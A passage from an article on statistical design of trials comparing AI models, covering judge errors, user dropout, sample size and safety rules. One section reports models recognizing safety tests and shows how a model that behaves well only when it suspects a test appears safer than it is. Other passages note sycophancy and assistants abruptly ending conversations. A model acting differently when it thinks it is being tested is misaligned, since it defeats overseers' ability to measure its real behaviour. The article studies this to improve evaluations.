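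The difference is small and appeared in an exploratory measure. These two groups clearly differed on only one of the four primary outcomes, which was how much people preferred friends and family to the AI for advice. The time they spent with other people didn't change.

An assistant's appeal can also fade. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that 2,028 UK adults entered, with a conversation every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to vary how much it acted as if it were seeking a relationship with the user. In the first session, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users' sadness about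 their conversations ending grew each week, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

These versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average effects. A one-session test would have greatly overestimated the versions' lasting appeal and missed the growing attachment.

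Time spent with an assistant is also a poor measure of benefit. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, in which voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text. This advantage shrank among heavy users. The trial can compare voice with text, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and people who were already lonely may have used it more, so the trial can't show the effects of heavy use.

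Some harms may not appear in a transcript. Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that mental health risk often builds up over days or weeks of conversation, while most safety tests score single replies or the end of a short script. Users can start sleeping badly, withdraw from other people or feel compelled to keep chatting even if the assistant never writes anything overtly unsafe. Two people can also write similar messages in very different states of mind. Morrin therefore recommends asking users how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to keep chatting, then following up on their sleep and behavior. Evaluators can also record how many turns pass before the first sign of risk.

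The primary outcome should be the benefit the assistant is supposed to provide, measured late enough for it to appear. For a tutor, this might be a test that students take without help a week later. User ratings are useful as secondary outcomes, because people won't use an assistant they dislike. Evaluators should also list the harms that would rule out an assistant, however well it does on the primary outcome.

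### When a judge makes different errors on different assistants

If nobody can ask the users, a language model often judges the outcome from the transcript. Let θ be an assistant's true success rate. The judge recognizes a success with probability q₁ (its sensitivity) and a failure with probability q₀ (its specificity). The share of conversations that it marks as successful is then

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

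If q₁ and q₀ are the same for two assistants, the difference between their scores is the true difference multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1. Any judge that does better than chance then ranks them correctly on average, but understates the difference.

The ranking can reverse if the judge's error rates differ between assistants. In the vaccine example, suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both policies and a specificity of 0.8 for "ask, then evidence". Suppose its specificity is only 0.6 for "correct, then ask why", because unconvinced users often end with a polite phrase that the judge mistakes for agreement.

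| | Ask, then evidence | Correct, then ask why | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Judge's score if specificity were 0.8 for both | 0.606 | 0.550 | 0.056 |
| Judge's score with the actual errors | 0.606 | 0.650 | −0.044 |
| Corrected with the first policy's error rates | 0.580 | 0.643 | −0.063 |
| Corrected with each policy's own error rates | 0.580 | 0.500 | 0.08 |

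The corrections use a formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend. It estimates the judge's error rates from conversations that people have also labeled:

θ̂ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The fourth row shows that using one assistant's error rates for both can make the comparison worse than leaving the scores uncorrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example with real models. Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.048 on a set of biology questions. One judge's raw scores put Gemma behind by 0.127, and correcting them with shared error rates put it behind by 0.330. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically significant in each analysis.

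Separate error rates remove this bias but can leave a noisy estimate. If people label 200 random conversations with each policy in the example and the judge scores an unlimited number, the corrected difference has a standard error of 0.067, compared with 0.050 from the human labels alone. The judge becomes useful with prediction-powered inference, described earlier for user simulators, which relies on the judge less when it is less accurate. Applied to each policy separately, it gives a standard error of about 0.039. In Fiedler's biology case, this method got the direction right but overestimated the lead at 0.149, because the judge was hardly better than chance on Gemma's answers.

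Judges also tend to favor text from their own model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models each conduct 200 consultations with simulated patients, then had the same models rank all eight conversations for each case. With the models' names hidden, judges ranked their own conversations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher on average than the other judges did. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that all four judges in a test of complaint handling favored their own model family, though GPT-5 did so least strongly. If two assistants come from different developers, the judge should therefore come from a third.

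Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models as judges on three collections of questions about whether one sentence follows from or explains another. On 50 questions, every model disagreed with the human answer. If their errors had been independent, each collection would be expected to have fewer than one such question. The models' majority vote beat the best single model on only one collection.

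### Users who leave

Late outcomes create another problem, because some users will not report them. Suppose 1,000 users talk to an assistant that follows "correct, then ask why", and another 1,000 to one that follows "ask, then evidence". Under each policy, 90% of the users who engaged answer the survey a week later. Of the users who pushed back, 30% answer under the first policy and 80% under the second.

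| Policy | Reaction | Users | Answered | Successes among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, then ask why | Engaged | 500 | 450 | 315 |
| Correct, then ask why | Pushed back | 500 | 150 | 45 |
| Ask, then evidence | Engaged | 400 | 360 | 252 |
| Ask, then evidence | Pushed back | 600 | 480 | 240 |

Among users who answered, the success rate is 360/600 = 0.60 for the first policy and 492/840 = 0.586 for the second, but the true rates are 0.50 and 0.58. The first policy looks better because it drove away more of the users it had failed to help.

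Statisticians call a missing later outcome censoring. They can correct for it by giving more weight to the users who remain but resemble those who left. Let K_i be 1 if user i's outcome is available and 0 otherwise. The inverse-probability-of-censoring weight is

W_i = 1 / Π_t P(user i stays after turn t | H_it, still present)

and the estimated value is

V̂ = Σ K_i W_i Y_i / Σ K_i W_i

The product should also include the chance of answering the follow-up survey. In this example, departure depends only on the user's reaction, so users who engaged get a weight of 1/0.9. Those who pushed back get 1/0.3 under "correct, then ask why" and 1/0.8 under the other policy. For "correct, then ask why", the weighted number of successes is 315/0.9 + 45/0.3 = 500 out of 1,000, or the correct value of 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.58 for the other policy. In a SMART, the analyst multiplies these weights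 by the randomization weights.

The correction assumes that, given the recorded history, leaving is unrelated to the outcome. Randomizing the assistant's replies doesn't guarantee this, because users decide when to leave. If the angriest users who pushed back don't answer, the weighted estimate is still too high. Without any assumption about the missing users, the value of the first policy could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.76, and that of the second from 0.49 to 0.65. It is therefore better to keep collecting outcomes from users who left, perhaps by paying them to answer a one-question survey, than to rely on weights.

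Equal dropout in two groups is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias, since one assistant might lose its unhappy users and the other its contented ones. Ibrahim and colleagues lost 15.7% of the participants in their AI groups and found no significant difference in dropout between conditions. They kept participants with missing data in the analysis, using a model that makes an assumption similar to the one behind the weights. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of personalizing an assistant that gave relationship advice over five consecutive days. The study excluded anyone who missed a session, which could bias the comparison if personalization influenced who returned.

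Leaving a conversation doesn't always make an outcome missing. A user who quits after two turns but answers the survey a week later has a complete record, and quitting is one way the policy took effect. But a rating of the tenth reply doesn't exist for someone who left after the second. Weighting would estimate what the average rating would be if nobody left, which is of little use to a developer whose users can leave.

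In such cases, leaving should count as an outcome. If someone gives up on a support assistant before it solves their problem, the result should enter the average as a failure, scored 0. A user may also leave early because the first answer was enough, so the evaluator has to find out whether the problem was solved. If someone stops using a companion chatbot because they are seeing friends again, leaving may even count as a success. Reporting the number of departures for each assistant separately lets readers see whether a high average rating comes from a shrinking group of users.

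### How much information the data contain

Ratings from the same user resemble each other, so 1,000 ratings from 50 users contain less information than ratings from 1,000 different people. If each user gives m ratings and the correlation between a user's ratings is ρ, the effective number is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 50 users each give 20 ratings, and ratings from the same user have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 ratings are worth only 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 208, independent ratings. An analysis that treats all 1,000 as independent gives a standard error less than half as large as it should be. Collecting more ratings from the same users soon adds little, because even unlimited ratings from 50 users would count as at most 50 / 0.2 = 250 independent ratings.

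This penalty applies when each user talks to only one assistant. If all 50 users instead rate each assistant ten times, a generous user raises both averages, so their difference stays the same. The variance of the difference is then one sixth of what it would be with 25 users per assistant, provided all users have the same preference between the two. But a user's experience with the first assistant may influence how they react to the second, so this design suits short, separate tasks better than a study of changing beliefs.

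Tests with simulated users have the same structure, with scenarios in place of people. Let σ_s be the standard deviation of true success rates or average scores between scenarios and σ_r the standard deviation between repeated runs of one scenario. With S scenarios and k runs of each, the standard error is

√(σ_s²/S + σ_r²/(Sk))

With S = 100, σ_s = 0.3 and σ_r = 0.4, the standard error is 0.050 with one run per scenario and 0.033 with ten. More runs of the same 100 scenarios can't reduce it below 0.030, because they give no information about how the assistant would handle new ones. Using the same 1,000 conversations for 1,000 different scenarios would reduce the standard error to 0.016.

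Repeated runs are more useful in a paired test, where two assistants face the same scenarios. The relevant variation is then in the gap between the assistants from one scenario to the next. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.15 across scenarios, the standard error of the average gap is 0.059 with one run per assistant and scenario, and 0.023 with ten.

These formulas account only for random variation, not for a judge's errors. Lee and colleagues point out that earlier work on confidence intervals for model evaluations assumes the judge's labels are correct.

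### Several policies and several groups of users

A SMART with four embedded policies has six pairs to compare. In an ordinary four-arm trial of equally good policies, testing every pair at the 5% level would find at least one false difference about 20% of the time. Holm's method, which Ibrahim and colleagues used, keeps that chance to at most 5%. The analyst sorts the six p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. In the vaccine SMART, the p-value for the best policy's lead of 0.08 over the runner-up is below even the strictest threshold.

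Instead of picking a single winner, analysts can keep every policy that isn't clearly worse than the leader and choose among them by cost or simplicity. If they know beforehand that one policy is cheaper or takes less effort from users, they can test for non-inferiority, which means showing that it isn't worse by more than a margin they set in advance. Ghosh and colleagues developed such tests for SMARTs because many adaptive treatments are designed to save effort. Their weight-loss example tests whether people who get coaching only after a poor start lose about as much weight as people who get it from the beginning.

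If two assistant policies are compared with a non-inferiority margin of 0.05, the cheaper one passes if the lower confidence limit for the difference (cheaper minus other) is above −0.05. As in the cancer-screening trial, failing to find a significant difference is not enough to show non-inferiority.

Averages can also hide harm to a minority, as in the health-coach study, where some users did worse with constant tool use. Suppose a new assistant raises the success rate by 0.05 for 90% of users and lowers it by 0.20 for the other 10%. The average success rate still rises by 0.025. A trial with 2,000 users would include about 200 from the smaller group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting the harm if success rates are near 50%. If the assistant lowered that group's success rate by only 0.10, the chance would be 29%. Evaluators who worry about a particular group should therefore name it in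 advance and recruit more people from it than its share of the population would provide.

Some harmed users don't belong to any group that researchers could name beforehand. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who each week became sadder about conversations ending and liked the assistant less. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate is based on a one-sided test and each person's noisy trend, so it is more a reason to investigate further than a reliable rate. Severe harms are rarer. If none of 1,000 users suffers one, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000.

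### Keeping the assistants the same

If an assistant is updated during a trial, the trial tests two policies, which can differ in important ways. Morrin describes an OpenAI test of conversations about suicide and self-harm that ran up to 40 turns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave desirable responses less often as conversations grew longer, while the October version remained more stable.

The best protection against updates during the trial is to use a fixed version, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with a dated release of GPT-4o. If an update is unavoidable, both assistants should have users throughout the trial, and the analyst should compare them separately before and after the update. Comparing last month's users of one assistant with this month's users of another would mix the effect of the assistant with everything else that changed in between. The same precautions apply to the judge,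 the classifier and any user simulator.

Users can also change how an assistant behaves. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the model partway through a conversation to act more like a friend or more like a tool. These requests shifted the model's style by about four points on a ten-point scale when only a prompt set the style, but by less than 0.25 points when the researchers used their own method. A researcher measuring the effect of a style needs the style to stay constant, but a developer testing a prompt for deployment should let users override it, because they will also do so after release.

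If an assistant keeps notes, each conversation depends on earlier ones. The evaluator should therefore assign each user to one version for the whole study, so that notes from one version don't influence the other. The evaluator also has to decide whether users begin with an empty memory or their existing one, because the results may apply only to new users or only to established ones. Even if the notes are erased, users still remember earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat after every session, yet users of the sycophantic and neutral versions still felt increasingly understood over three weeks.

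A trial can randomize whether the assistant has memory. Half of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had an assistant that remembered earlier conversations, and they clearly noticed. Memory made them see the assistant as slightly more like a friend but had no detectable effect on how engaging they found it or on their emotional and social health. Akbulut and colleagues compared an assistant with memory, one that received a summary of an intake survey and one with neither. They found that closeness and perceived usefulness depended more on repeated use than on personalization. Without the group that had neither, it would have been easy to credit memory with changes that came from five days of conversation.

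### Assistants that recognize a test

An assistant may not behave normally in a simulated conversation if it can tell that it is being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests. Anthropic withheld the full results for one group of tests because the model often wrote that it thought it was being evaluated. The company suspected that the model also recognized other tests without mentioning it.

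*Evaluation Awareness* (hugobowne) reports that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made such comments about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in an automated audit. Anthropic attributes most of the increase to more frequent refusals and changes in their wording, rather than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests. Counts of such comments are therefore only a rough measure of how often a model recognizes a test.

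The main danger in a comparison is that one assistant recognizes tests more often than the other. Suppose both behave badly in 10% of ordinary conversations, but the second recognizes 60% of simulated conversations as tests and always behaves well in those. It then behaves badly in only 4% of the simulated conversations and appears much safer than the first.

Removing the conversations in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem. In the Mythos audit, the clear cases of this came mainly from the most extreme scenarios, so removing them would leave an easier test for the model that recognized more of those scenarios as tests. It is better to make the scenarios look like ordinary use, report how often each assistant mentions being tested, and check the result on conversations with real users.

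### Which replies may be randomized?

A trial may randomize between two replies only if informed people consider both acceptable and don't know which is better. Withholding crisis support from someone who has mentioned suicide is never acceptable. A trial could still randomize how the assistant offers that support, such as whether it first asks about the person's situation or first gives a crisis line number, if clinicians approve both versions.

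Some assistants abruptly end the conversation when a user raises a dangerous topic, which looks cautious but isn't necessarily safe. Morrin notes that early or imposed endings in psychotherapy are associated with worse outcomes, though this doesn't prove that any particular chatbot rule does harm. Morrin therefore proposes supervised experiments that compare ways of ending a conversation and different levels of sycophancy.

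The studies described above give some reason to expect harm from sycophancy, so it would be hard to justify making an assistant more sycophantic than usual for people at risk of delusions. Randomly making it less sycophantic for some of them would answer much the same question without giving anyone more flattering replies than usual. Cheng and colleagues limited the risk by asking participants to recall fairly minor conflicts. Replies that might be dangerous should be tested on simulated users, such as those in SIM-VAIL, before any person sees them.

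A small pilot can reveal harmful behavior that nobody planned. Akbulut and colleagues piloted their system with 119 people and noticed that the model sometimes intensified the emotional content of conversations. They changed the instructions in every condition before the main study began.

Researchers have to get consent before the conversation, since a person in crisis can't properly weigh the risks of an experiment. People should know that chance will influence the assistant's replies, what data the researchers will keep, and how to stop. They don't learn this by accepting a product's general terms of use. Researchers may have to withhold the exact hypothesis until the end, because knowing it could change how people respond. At the end of their study, Akbulut and colleagues told participants which version they had used and offered to delete their data.

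Each participant also needs a quick way to end the session. Kirk and colleagues included a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. In other trials, the system could stop randomizing when it detects a sign of danger and pass the conversation to a trained person. The analysis should still include the participant's outcome in their randomly assigned group. Otherwise, the trial would discard the cases that show an assistant is harmful.

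The trial as a whole needs a stopping rule that specifies who reviews the data, how often, and what result would end it. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If two equally good assistants are compared at five evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, at least one check will show a significant difference about 14% of the time. Requiring a p-value below 0.016 at each check brings this back to 5%. The rule can require stronger evidence to stop for benefit than for harm, since continuing a harmful trial does more damage than ending a harmless one early. A single death or serious injury should lead to an immediate review, whatever the statistics show.

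### A checklist

Before the first conversation, the evaluators should write down:

- **Population and outcome:** who the users are, which benefit decides the comparison and when they will measure it, and which harms would rule out an assistant.
- **Judge:** who labels the outcomes, and how many conversations people will label for each assistant.
- **Departures:** how they will follow up with users who leave, and when leaving counts as a failure.
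- **Sample size:** the numbers of users, scenarios and runs, and the smallest difference that would matter.
- **Comparisons:** which policies and groups of users they will compare, and how they will correct for multiple tests.
- **Versions:** the exact model, instructions and memory settings, and what happens if one of them changes.
- **Realism:** how they will check whether an assistant recognizes the test.
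- **Safety:** which replies chance may decide, how a participant can stop, and who can end the trial.
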